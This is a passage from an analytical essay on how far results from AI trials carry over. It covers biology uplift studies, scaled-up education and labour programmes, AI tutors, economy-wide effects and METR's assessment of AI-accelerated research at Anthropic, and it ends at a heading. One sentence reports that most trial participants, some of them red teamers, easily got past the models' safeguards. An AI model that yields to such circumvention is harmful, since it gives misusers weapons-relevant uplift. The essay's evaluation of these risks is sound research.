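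But Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect on this task depended on reasoning scores, earlier biology experience or earlier use of AI. This is only weak evidence that the choice of participants made no difference, because the other main tasks had too few successes for the same test and a sample of 153 could easily miss a moderate difference.

Attackers may also differ from students in motivation and resources. AI helped Active Site's participants make early progress, and a more determined person might turn that progress into a finished product. But a determined person might also be more likely to succeed without AI, which would leave less for AI to add. An attacker who works in secret can't easily ask an expert for help, so a chatbot could be more valuable to them than to a student, but they may lack the equipment to follow its advice. We therefore can't tell whether the uplift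 measured in students is higher or lower than it would be for attackers. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Volunteers also differ from the people they represent in their skill with AI. Some of the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had evaluated language models or written prompts for them, and the participants included expert red teamers, who test models by trying to misuse them. Almost 90% of the participants with AI access gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, which may partly reflect this experience. Anthropic hired the participants for one of its 2025 planning trials through SepalAI and Mercor, two firms that supply specialists to AI companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). People who work through such firms may also be unusually good with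 chatbots.

If so, these trials probably overstate the uplift for an ordinary person with no biology training. They could still understate it for an attacker who has spent months learning to use the models. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

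## What changes when a small trial becomes mass use?

A pilot's results can mislead even when its participants are typical, because the programme changes as it grows. Different people run it, usually with less supervision, and later users may be less keen than early ones. Researchers who study scaling call the resulting loss of effect a voltage drop.

### Why do effects shrink?

*What Can We Learn from Experiments?* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2017) groups the reasons a pilot's result may not hold at scale into three kinds. A positive result may have been a statistical accident, the participants may have been unusually responsive, or the pilot may have run under conditions that can't be reproduced for everyone. Opower's energy letters reached the most responsive households first, so each new group saved less than the one before.

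Good staff are often the hardest condition to reproduce. A pilot that needs 20 tutors can hire the best 20 applicants, but a programme that needs 20,000 has to accept weaker ones or pay much more. California ran into this problem after 1996, when it cut class sizes across the state, partly because of the trial in Tennessee. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) found that smaller classes raised scores, but that schools staffed the extra classrooms with many inexperienced and uncertified teachers, which offset some of the gain.

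People also follow a programme less closely when nobody is checking. Al-Ubaydli, List and colleagues compare this with medicine, where patients outside a trial often skip doses that trial staff would have reminded them to take.

Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues (2017) point out in *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* that interest groups may ignore a pilot but fight a national programme. They also discuss changes in wages and prices, which appear only when a programme reaches many people.

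### Kenya's contract teachers

In a trial in western Kenya, a charity paid for extra primary-school teachers on short contracts, and their pupils learned more. The Kenyan government then decided to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues ran a trial alongside this reform to test whether the government could get the same result (*Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, 2018).

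They selected 192 schools from across the country. A lottery gave 64 schools a contract teacher from the charity World Vision, 64 a contract teacher from the Ministry of Education, and 64 no extra teacher. The charity and the ministry offered teachers the same contract.

The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the ministry's teachers had no detectable effect. Because of the lottery, differences between regions or pupils are unlikely to explain the gap. The charity didn't simply hire better teachers either, since the teachers' measured characteristics accounted for little of the gap.

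Bold and colleagues found that the ministry monitored schools less and paid salaries later. The teachers' union also fought the scheme, and the government eventually promised the contract teachers permanent jobs. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry that the school won't renew a short contract. The first trial could hardly have revealed this political response, because a charity hiring teachers in one part of the country was little threat to the union.

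### Teaching by learning level in India

Pratham, an Indian charity, groups children by what they can already do instead of by age. In an early trial in two cities, its remedial teaching raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations in the second year. Pratham then tried to get government teachers to use the method in the states of Bihar and Uttarakhand. The teachers liked the training, but most kept teaching the official syllabus to the whole class.

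Pratham and the researchers redesigned the programme. In Haryana, schools set aside an hour a day and regrouped their pupils for it, and government supervisors trained by Pratham helped the teachers. Language scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's own staff and volunteers ran short, intensive camps in government schools, and language scores rose by 0.70 standard deviations.

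The effect therefore carried over to government schools, but only after Pratham changed how teachers spent their day. Even then, government teachers achieved about a fifth of the gain that the charity's own people did.

### How often is a positive pilot a false alarm?

A programme's effect can seem to shrink when it expands, even if nothing about the programme changes, because organisations expand the pilots that went well, and some of those went well by chance.

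Suppose researchers pilot 100 programmes, of which ten really work. Each pilot has a power of 80%, which means that it detects a real effect 80% of the time. The significance level is 5%, which here means that 5% of useless programmes appear to work. On average, eight of the ten effective programmes pass the test, and so do 4.5 of the 90 useless ones. That makes 12.5 positive results, of which 36% are false alarms. The general formula is:

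False-alarm share = α(1 − π) ÷ [α(1 − π) + power × π]

Here α is the significance level and π is the prior, the share of piloted programmes that really work. With α at 5%, the formula gives:

| Programmes that really work | False alarms at 80% power | False alarms at 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 13% | 37% |
| 50% | 6% | 20% |

The usual two-sided test at the 5% level lets only 2.5% of useless programmes look beneficial, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 36% to 22%. But researchers who measure several outcomes and emphasise the best one raise that chance again. If a second, independent pilot is also positive, the chance falls much further, from 36% to about 3%.

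The prior is hard to estimate if failed pilots go unreported. CGD proposes a public register of pilots that never led to a full trial, with prizes for researchers who report them.

### Three AI tutors

Three trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors under very different conditions.

The largest gain came from Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools. Teachers had five to six hours of training. In half of their mathematics lessons, they set a goal, wrote opening prompts and had pairs of students work through the topic with the Gemini model. A charity stationed a monitor at each school to charge the devices and fix technical problems. After eight weeks, students in the classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than those in ordinary classes, enough to move a student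 from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Students who were behind in mathematics already had daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website with an AI tutor called Khanmigo. In the remaining grades, most schools used other practice software. The programme raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations a year overall, and by 0.08 in the second year.

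Khanmigo probably contributed little to this gain. Although 96% of students messaged it at least once, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gain per hour of practice was also similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI.

The trial by Liu and colleagues tested an AI study assistant at the University of Maryland. Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, and by a less certain 0.29 across all courses. Recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions fell by 0.90 standard deviations. But the assistant was a link on the course website that students could ignore, and Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that only about 15% of the students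 with access used it. The university has put off a wider release.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| How students got the tool | Teacher-led lessons, with a monitor at each school | Supervised remedial sessions | Optional link on the course website |
| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Remedial sessions, often with other software | Ordinary courses |
| Actual use | About 15 hours per class | 10.8 hours of practice in year two, with few messages to the AI | About 15% of students ever used it |
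| Effect of the offer, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 a year, +0.08 in year two | −0.37 in matched sections, −0.29 overall |

### Being offered a tool and using it

All three headline results measure the effect of offering the tool, whether or not people used it. Researchers can estimate the effect of using it with the same method that Cui and colleagues applied to Copilot:

Effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ share of people who use the tool because of the offer

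The formula is correct only if the offer has no effect on people who don't use the tool.

In Sierra Leone, 69% of students completed the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Dividing 0.258 by 0.69 gives 0.37, and the published estimate, after some further adjustments, is 0.38. But this calculation treats a student who spent 11 hours with Gemini as a non-user and credits that student's gains to those who passed 12 hours. The same report estimates a gain of 0.016 per hour, or 0.19 for 12 hours. A reader who sees only the 0.38 could therefore expect twice as much from 12 hours of lessons as the hourly estimate from the same data supports.

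In the second year in Tennessee, the effect of the offer was 0.084, and students spent an average of 61% of their terms in the remedial programme. Oreopoulos and Low therefore estimate a gain of 0.14 for a full year of participation. Khan, who founded the organisation that makes the software, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that this is the number to "anchor on". It is a reasonable estimate for a student who stays in the sessions all year, but it may be too high if students who left kept some of the benefit. "Participation" means being in the sessions, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of talking to the AI tutor.

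The same calculation casts doubt on the Maryland result. If the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations came from the 15% of students who used the assistant, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. The share of users might have been higher in the matched sections, but even the smaller estimate for all courses implies a fall of 1.9. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) notes that about 40% of users had only one session, and argues that such a large effect from so little use isn't believable.

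The offer could have lowered grades in some other way. Instructors with the assistant received suggested talking points and a weekly email about its use, so they may have taught differently. Their students may also have felt freer to use other chatbots. The difference could also be due to chance, because the lottery assigned only 30 instructors. If a few strict graders landed in the group with the assistant, their marks would look like harm from AI.

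Whether the effect of offering a tool or the effect of using it matters more depends on the decision. A university about to give everyone a tool should look at the effect of offering it, because many students will ignore it there too. The effect of use is more relevant to assessing misuse, since a person who wants help with a weapon will presumably open the chatbot. An average across people who barely tried the tool would understate how much it helps that person.

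### How much could delivery and use explain?

The amount of use explains only part of the difference in gains between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In the second year in Tennessee, each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.008 standard deviations, roughly half the hourly gain in Sierra Leone. If the Tennessee students had practised for 15 hours instead of 10.8 at the same rate, their gain would have been about 0.12 instead of 0.08, which would close only a fifth of the gap. The comparison is rough because the trials used different tests and both hourly estimates are uncertain.

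Better delivery might explain why students gained more from each hour in Sierra Leone. Teachers there planned lessons around Gemini and discussed the results with the class, while in Tennessee each student had to decide whether to ask Khanmigo for help. But the comparison groups also differed, because students without Gemini had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. Many students in the Tennessee comparison group had other software that adapted to their level, so a tool of the same quality would add less there.

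Within Sierra Leone, grade 8 students gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 students lost 0.08. Delivery also can't easily explain this difference, because both grades had the same training and monitors. Part of the reason may be that students who were already good at mathematics gained more.

Some of the gain in Sierra Leone may be luck. The trial's estimate was 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. A review cited in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) puts the median effect in randomized trials of school programmes at 0.10. If that were the true effect in Sierra Leone, a trial this precise would find a statistically significant gain only about 14% of the time, and those significant estimates would average 0.28. The published result is therefore consistent with a lucky trial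 of a much less effective tool, as well as with a true effect of 0.26. Only further trials can separate these possibilities.

Li and colleagues' own trial suggests that how instructors use AI matters at universities as well. They encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their classes, such as coaching agents and simulated clients for students to interview, and gave them technical support. Among 7,200 students at 19 universities, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when each class counted equally, and by 0.32 when each student counted equally.

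Li and colleagues attribute their result to instructors' control over the tools, and contrast it with studies in which researchers imposed one design on everyone. The Maryland assistant only partly fits this contrast, because instructors there could choose its materials and switch it from giving answers to guiding students towards them. Bartanen notes, however, that only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on. Control may matter less than the time, help and interest to use it. Instructors who joined a trial to build AI tools probably have more of all three than most colleagues, so the gain could shrink if every university adopted the approach.

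A cleaner test keeps the software the same and varies the support. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal did this in 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh (*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*). All the schools had Khan Academy, and stronger help with putting it into practice led to large learning gains.

Supporting users doesn't always improve results. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor for elementary-school students. Nearly half of the students assigned to use it alone never did, even though time was set aside for it. Adding a human tutor to encourage students raised use by one to four minutes a week, but Oreopoulos and Low note that it didn't raise achievement.

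### What can a developer copy?

AI tutoring avoids one of the main reasons effects shrink as programmes grow, which is that they run out of good tutors. The ten-millionth student can use the same model as the first. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student a year and struggle to find staff. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student, in sessions that the schools already staffed.

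Developers can also build some of the delivery into the product. In Tennessee, the software used each student's latest test scores to choose their exercises, and it would do the same in any school that gives that test. Oreopoulos and Low distinguish such features from the help the research team gave schools, which other schools may not get.

A software update reaches every school at once, but it may not change what students do. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise, so students no longer had to click on it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it.

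Each place that adopts an AI tool still has to arrange its own training and supervision and integrate the tool with existing work. CGD suggests that results may differ more between teams delivering the same AI tool than between different tools. If so, a pilot by an expert team gives little evidence of what an ordinary school or company would achieve. One remedy is for the trial to include a version that would be feasible at scale.

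Few trials have involved the organisations that would have to run a large programme. CGD found that governments took part in 10.7% of AI trials in the American Economic Association's registry, compared with 14.1% of all trials there. Fairless cites a survey of charities' community-health-worker programmes in which around 60% used an AI tool, but only one of 28 reported meaningful integration with the public health system.

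Gemini itself could reach every school in Sierra Leone that has devices and an internet connection. But the trial also relied on one monitor for each of its 12 schools. A programme in 1,000 schools would need 1,000 monitors or a way to manage without them, and the trial did not test whether the gain would persist without monitors.

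## Does a faster task mean more output for a laboratory or an economy?

Even if an AI tool helps each user as much at scale as it did in a trial, total output may rise by more or less than the trial suggests. Users compete with other people, sell to them and pass work on to them, so a trial that measures only the users misses the effects on everyone else. Economists use the term "general equilibrium effects" for changes in prices, wages, competition and behaviour that appear only when many people get a treatment. Small trials rarely cause these changes, and when a trial does, they often affect the control group too, which distorts the comparison. Researchers designed two large experiments, one in France and one in Kenya, to measure effects on people outside a programme, and found that a programme can help or harm them.

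### Job seekers in France

In 2006 the French employment ministry launched a scheme that paid private firms to find stable jobs for young people with at least two years of higher education who had been out of work for more than six months. In intensive counselling of this kind, each caseworker has about 30 clients instead of 120. The firms received a third of their fee when a client joined, a third if the client got a contract of at least six months, and the rest if the job lasted that long. If the number of vacancies is fixed, such a scheme could help its clients without increasing employment, because each client who gets a job takes a vacancy that someone else would have filled.

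Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects*, tested for this with two lotteries. They grouped 235 local employment areas into 47 sets of five similar areas. The first lottery set the share of eligible job seekers in each area who would be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). The second determined which job seekers got the offer. In the 0% areas, nobody could lose a job to a client of the scheme, so job seekers there formed a clean control group.

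According to a summary by J-PAL, people who got the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to find long-term work than people in the same area who didn't. But those who didn't get it were 2.1 points less likely to find such work than job seekers in the control areas, where no one got the offer. The offer therefore raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points. Without the control areas, the estimate would have been 2.5 points, about six times the actual effect.

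In an earlier analysis, Crépon and colleagues found displacement only among men. It was greater in weak labour markets and where educated job seekers competed mostly with each other. They estimated then that the scheme created about twice as many jobs as it took from others, but concluded in their later paper that it had very little net benefit. The size of the loss to others is therefore uncertain, but it was large enough to change their conclusion about the scheme.

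### Cash transfers in Kenya

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, found the opposite. A charity gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages got the money, and also varied the share of villages in an area that got it, from a third to two-thirds. The payments amounted to over 15% of the local economy's annual output, enough to affect people who received nothing.

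Recipients consumed and owned more. Local firms and households that received no payment also gained, and prices hardly rose. When a family spends its payment at a local shop, the shopkeeper has more to spend too. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar paid out raised local output by $2.50, so about $10.5 million in payments would have added roughly $26 million.

A simple comparison of treated and untreated people errs in opposite directions in the two experiments:

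Measured gap = effect on the treated − effect on the untreated

Both effects on the right are relative to a place without the programme. In France the second is negative, so subtracting it makes the gap too large. In Kenya it is positive, so the gap is too small. A government needs a different number, the average effect on everyone:

Average effect = p × effect on the treated + (1 − p) × effect on the untreated

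Here p is the share of people treated. The table applies both formulas with p = 0.5. The second row uses invented numbers with the same signs as the Kenyan results.

| | Effect on the treated | Effect on the untreated | Measured gap | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, percentage points | 0.4 | −2.1 | 2.5 | −0.85 |
| Invented example, dollars a month | 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The French estimates are too rough to establish that the scheme reduced employment, but they show that a sound estimate of the gap between two groups can have a different sign from the effect on the whole population.

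### When every worker has the tool

Suppose 100 translators each translate ten pages a day at $30 a page, and an AI tool can double their speed. If only one translator gets the tool, they can translate 20 pages a day and earn $600 instead of $300. A trial would correctly show that AI doubles a translator's output and income.

Now suppose all 100 get it. They could translate 2,000 pages a day, but customers don't want that many at the old price. The price falls to $15, and customers buy 1,500 pages. That is enough work for 75 translators, who each earn $300 as before, while the other 25 have none. Output rises by 50% instead of 100%, and the gain goes to the customers. If demand had grown more, all 100 might have kept their jobs and earned more. The trial contains no information about demand, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

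Spillovers within a company can also help or hurt the control group. A developer with an AI assistant may submit more code for colleagues to review, including colleagues in the control group, who then get less of their own work done. Another developer may use AI to build a testing tool that the whole team uses, including the control group. If attackers and defenders both adopt AI, each can cancel part of the other's gains.

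### From tasks to an economy

To get from trials to a whole economy, economists often use an approximation known as Hulten's theorem:

Gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's costs in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for about 0.5% less. This approximation is most accurate when the saving is small, because people then have little reason to rearrange their work around it.

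The best-known application to AI is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu used estimates that AI could affect about 20% of work tasks in the US and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The trials of customer-support agents and professional writers suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs, which is about 14.4% of total costs because labour makes up a little over half of the cost of such tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the trials had tested tasks that are easy to learn and to check, and AI might save less on harder ones.

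Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year, using the same formula with different inputs. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, or about 6.8 points over a decade, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. The formula alone therefore settles very little, because reasonable people can choose inputs that differ several-fold, and the formula multiplies those differences together.

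Other critics object because the calculation leaves out new products, faster scientific research and later improvements in the models. Acemoglu discusses new tasks but warns that some of them, such as manipulating people online, could make society worse off even if they add to measured output. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because its savings figures come from studies of AI tools from 2023 or earlier. Anyone who repeats the calculation with newer trial results still has to assume that the participants, tasks and conditions in the trials resemble the rest of the economy.

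### Earnings and employment

Another approach is to look for the effects directly in economic records, as Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did for Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that seemed likely to be affected by chatbots, such as software development, teaching and journalism, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes in earnings between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

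"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations studied, with confidence intervals that ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, far less than the gains in most trials, and workers received only 3% to 7% of the value of their productivity gains as higher pay. At those rates, a worker who saves 3% of their time would earn at most about 0.2% more, a difference almost impossible to detect.

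A finding of no effect on earnings is therefore compatible with a real gain in output that goes to employers or customers, as in the translation example. The study also has no equivalent of the French trial's control areas, so its comparison of users with non-users would miss a fall in pay that chatbots caused across a whole occupation. The survey did find some effects on non-users. Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including some who didn't use them, such as teachers who now had to check whether students had written their own homework.

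Averages can also hide losses in one group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Firms may have cut hiring instead of pay. But the study was observational, and technology firms were also cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, so AI may explain only part of the fall.

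These studies cover the period before AI agents became widely used, and agents could have much larger effects. But Chen and Stratton (2026) found that only part of the gains in coding carries through to a firm's output, which suggests that the gap between task gains and output gains hasn't disappeared with newer tools.

### Bottlenecks

One reason for this gap is that jobs consist of several kinds of work, and AI speeds up only some of them. If a share s of the working time becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by:

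Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ k]

Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 1.8 times as fast, the speed-up in METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5. Ten hours of work would then take 7.8 hours, with 5 for the unaffected half and 2.8 for the other, so the researcher would be 1.29 times as fast overall. Even if AI did its half instantly, the researcher would only be twice as fast, because the other five hours would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

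Scientists report this kind of bottleneck. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels and may include too many frequent AI users, but this is unlikely to have made them report a backlog they didn't have.

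Checking AI output also uses up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. How long checking takes depends on the field. A computer can check a formal proof, but a biologist may have to make a predicted protein and test it in living cells.

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test four of them. If AI doubles the number of ideas to twenty, the laboratory can still test only four. A trial would show a doubling if it counted ideas but no change if it counted completed experiments. The laboratory makes more discoveries only if AI also helps it choose better ideas or run tests faster.

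### Where does the saved time go?

The formula for bottlenecks assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but a tool that makes one kind of work cheap gives them a reason to do more of it. Consider the researcher again, with half of the work now 1.8 times as fast. There are three simple possibilities:

- If every project still needs both kinds of work in the old proportions, the researcher produces 1.29 times as much.
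- If the researcher keeps spending half the day on each kind, and extra work of one kind can partly make up for a lack of the other, output rises by a factor of about 1.34. This is the square root of 1.8, and comes from a standard formula in economics called Cobb–Douglas.
- If the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, the researcher can drop the slow kind and produce 1.8 times as much.

The choice between these assumptions can matter more than the precision of the trial. For example, Tamkin and McCrory's figures for Claude are an 80% time saving on 11% of work. If the mix of work stays fixed, the overall gain would be just under 10%. If people do five times as much of the accelerated work in the same hours, and its value holds up as in the second case, the gain would be nearly twice as large and close to the 17% they reported.

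People can spend the time AI saves on things of little value, so METR's survey of technical workers asked about value as well as speed. It asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. Respondents reported smaller gains in value than in speed.

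Speed can also understate value. AI may let someone do valuable work that was previously out of reach, which a question about the speed of their usual tasks would not measure. METR expects speed to overstate value in most cases, and the survey answers are consistent with that, though they can't show whether either figure is accurate.

Respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is consistent with a belief that AI makes them much more productive, but it is weak evidence that AI does so. METR estimated the salaries with an AI model, some people offered more than their whole salary, and employers receive much of the benefit. METR recommends that companies also survey managers and staff who study productivity, since they may judge the value of a colleague's work more accurately than the colleague does.

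The same doubt applies to counts of code. All of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but only if a line of code is still worth as much as it was before the agents.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can also measure the pace of research as a whole instead of the speed of individual tasks. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work.

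METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

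When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The public figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

There is no second Anthropic without AI to serve as a control, so METR had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.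 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is close to 2 raised to the power of 0.8, or 1.74.

Outsiders can't check the report's main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the removed material included "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that this material could speed up other AI developers. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities work before METR had reached a conclusion.

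METR disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing and could publish its main conclusions freely. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but disagrees with Anthropic in finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR thought Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. METR's independence makes its judgment more credible, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

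The result also covers only tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR doesn't know how far it extends to work with less clear goals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published two weeks later, tested some of that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. If choosing good research questions is a bottleneck, progress on well-specified tasks could double while the discovery of new methods speeds up much less.

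### From a faster researcher to faster progress

AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth in capabilities. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast, because (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

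Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power are equally important, and the supply of computing power is fixed, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the speed-up in labour. To improve algorithms three times as fast, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Cotra thinks they may currently have to work closer to ten times as fast, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new idea takes more work.

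The table starts with a speed-up in research labour and applies these steps in reverse to estimate the pace of progress. The figures are based on the assumption that algorithms used to contribute half of progress, and they don't account for easy ideas running out.

| Starting figure | Speed-up in labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold speed-up on half of the work | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
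| METR's survey, value | 1.4 to 2 | 1.18 to 1.41 | 1.09 to 1.21 |
| METR's survey, speed | 3 | 1.73 | 1.37 |
| Highest estimates in Anthropic's staff polls | 12 | 3.46 | 2.23 |

In the first row, a 1.8-fold speed-up on a task therefore adds only 7% to the pace of progress. That speed-up is relative to an older model, not to working without AI. Most of the survey respondents worked outside the leading AI companies, and they answered in early 2026, months before METR's assessment.

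The bottom row comes close to METR's doubling, but the match only weakly supports either number. Anthropic's staff gave their estimates in informal Slack polls, and METR largely discounted them because the respondents had not thought about them for long. The square root, which gives labour a weight of 0.5, is also an assumption. With that weight, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes a ninefold speed-up in labour. If labour mattered more than experiments, with a weight of 0.7, it would take about a fivefold speed-up, and with a weight of 0.3, about 39-fold.

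In April 2026, Anthropic took seriously a staff estimate that its Mythos model made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, in meetings as well as in coding. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely at the time. By the method in the table, a fourfold gain would have raised the overall pace by 50%.

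If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, researchers sped up by AI have already gone well past what a strict bottleneck in computing power would allow. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that this rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiments would hold back AI research. METR found no bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Davidson still thinks computing power could become the limit later. For instance, some new algorithms may work only in larger models, and researchers would then have to wait for more computing power however fast they worked.

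## How long does a result hold when the models keep changing?

A trial measures an effect at one point in time, and the effect may be different a year later even for the same people doing the same work. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, used several years of data on the same farmers in Ghana and India, and found that the return on money spent at planting time depended heavily on the rain that fell afterwards. An estimate from a single year had only a 5% chance of coming within 30 percentage points of the return farmers could expect on average.

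A bigger sample doesn't solve this, because farmers in the same area all have the same weather in a given year. The full uncertainty has two parts:

Variance of a one-year estimate = sampling variance + variance of the true effect between years

Suppose the standard error from sampling is 10 percentage points, and the true return varies between years with a standard deviation of 40. The usual 95% interval extends about 20 points on either side of the estimate. An interval that also allows for the weather extends about 81 points. Researchers with one year of data generally report the narrow interval, because they cannot estimate how much the true return varies between years.

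Rosenzweig and Udry found similar variation outside farming. In Indonesia, the return to schooling changed with the oil price and the exchange rate. Duflo's estimate of that return happened to be close to the average for the decade, but data from another census year would have made it considerably higher. Rosenzweig and Udry also cite a reanalysis of a well-known deworming trial, which suggests that its estimated effects may be up to twice what they would have been in a year of typical rainfall, when people would have had fewer worms.

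Rosenzweig and Udry addressed this problem in farming by estimating how strongly returns respond to rain, then using long rainfall records to work out the range of likely returns. They also tested a shortcut, comparing wetter and drier villages within one year. In Ghana, this gave different answers from following the same farmers over time. Comparing heavy and light users of AI in one year could be an equally poor guide to what happens when everyone uses it more.

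### A trend as well as fluctuations

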